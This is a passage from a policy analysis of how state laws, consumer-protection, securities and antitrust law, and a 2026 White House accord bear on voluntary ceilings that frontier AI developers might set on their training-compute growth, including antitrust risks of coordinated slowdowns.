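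Illinois and New York largely followed California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to assess and disclose how they manage risks (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026), but it adds no provision specific to compute growth.

Illinois adds the most useful check, a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028. The law also has rules on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), so the public could learn about a breach the developer hadn't mentioned. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).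 A customer or rival who suspected a breach could complain but not sue under the law.

Consumer-protection law bans deceptive claims that are likely to affect customers' choices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against companies that broke published privacy promises, so a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The law is probably harder to apply to a compute ceiling, because customers choose services partly for privacy, but few are likely to choose one because its developer limits compute growth. The FTC would have a stronger case against a developer that falsely claimed to have kept its ceiling than against one that only missed its target.

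Securities law applies to developers with publicly traded shares, such as Anthropic. It largely protects forward-looking statements that come with proper warnings, except those in a company's initial public offering. Investors could sue a developer that announced a ceiling it already planned to exceed, but they would have to show that the false statement cost them money. That could be hard, because a developer that broke its ceiling to train a better model might be worth more. The risk of lawsuits can also make companies less willing to promise anything, which may be why Anthropic's prospectus distanced the company from Amodei's call to pace the frontier.

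### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord has each company set up four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

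The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. It also sets no limit on how fast they develop AI, so a company could follow it completely while increasing training compute at any rate. Its text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. That would make the audits compulsory but still let each company set its own pace.

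The accord could reduce risk if it led companies to do more safety work, but Gan's model suggests that competition would offset part of the gain. If every lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from customers. The chance of catastrophe in the model still falls, from 75% to 54%. Combining the same safety share with a common rule on research lowers it to 4%.

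### Why competitors can't simply agree

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including plain agreements to limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could classify a shared slowdown as a limit on output, and lists limits on training compute among the kinds of coordination that raise antitrust questions.

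A safety motive may not help under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. A compute ceiling differs from an ordinary limit on output, because chips taken off research can serve more customers today. But customers would wait longer for better models, and a court could count that as harm.

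Some lawyers think a shared slowdown could be legal as part of a wider collaboration. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, relies on the "ancillary restraints" doctrine, which permits restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. According to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*, 11 states and the District of Columbia took a narrow view of the doctrine in a comment to federal regulators. They want a restriction to be subordinate to the project and reasonably necessary for it. A temporary limit during joint safety testing might pass that test, but a permanent ceiling on growth with no joint project probably wouldn't.

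European law creates similar uncertainty. The European Commission accepted the carmakers' 1998 agreement on emissions, but Clubic notes that the Commission later fined carmakers about $1 billion over another agreement. These companies had worked together on cleaner technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The case is only a partial parallel, because an AI slowdown would have the opposite aim. The view reported in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* contradicts Gan's model, in which competition is the main reason the labs move so fast.

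In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, they claim that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's essay, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Public support alone doesn't prove an agreement, but the case shows that slowing down, like breaking a promise, can lead to a lawsuit.

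Even a ceiling that one company publishes alone carries some antitrust risk if it depends on what competitors do. In 2006 the FTC accused the coupon publisher Valassis of inviting a rival to collude by describing its pricing plans on an earnings call. A developer that offered to limit its compute growth for as long as its rivals did the same could face a similar accusation.

### Exemptions and safer forms of cooperation

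AI companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that his company, Anthropic and Google could work together on safety without a waiver. These positions are compatible if Lehane meant sharing safety information and the broader request was about the pace of development.

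Competition officials are sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any company with a specific concern. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. There has been no federal guidance on collaboration between competitors since regulators withdrew the previous version in December 2024.

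In a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. AI companies might be able to share model vulnerabilities and incident reports on the same basis. Mondaq points out that this doesn't settle whether they can coordinate pace or release dates, and agreeing on a compute ceiling raises the same kind of harder question.

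Companies could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter would make a shared ceiling legally safer but wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research and standards work, though a bare promise to grow more slowly may not qualify. A law imposing the shared limit is the safest option, because the companies then don't have to agree among themselves.

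### Do voluntary limits prepare for a law or delay it?

Voluntary limits could produce the measurements and habits that a later law would need, much as Karnofsky hoped early safety commitments would lead to better rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence for future regulation. Elham Tabassi, a Brookings researcher quoted by DT Next, says regulation won't have power without scientifically valid ways to test and measure models.

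Recent history partly supports this. Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and states later made them compulsory. Lawmakers could copy those frameworks, but they have no published ceiling on compute growth to start from.

Critics think voluntary limits can delay effective rules. The carmakers' 1998 agreement came almost 11 years before the EU regulation that replaced it. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors thought major AI developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and wanted regulation that applied before models came out. The objection about delay is stronger where lawmakers are ready to act. President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in September 2026, so a voluntary ceiling then had little federal legislation to delay, but it could still weaken support for state action.

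Critics also object that the leading companies would write rules that protect their own position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told DT Next that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The design of a compute ceiling affects how far newcomers can catch up with the leader. Suppose every developer may triple its largest training run each year. If a leader starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, a newcomer starts at 10²⁵, and both grow as fast as allowed, the leader's largest run will always be 100 times the size of the newcomer's. Exempting developers below a tenth of the leader's level would let the newcomer narrow the gap to a factor of ten. A single FLOP limit for everyone, raised each year, would let newcomers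 catch up fully, but it would bind the largest developer first, which gives that company a reason to oppose it.
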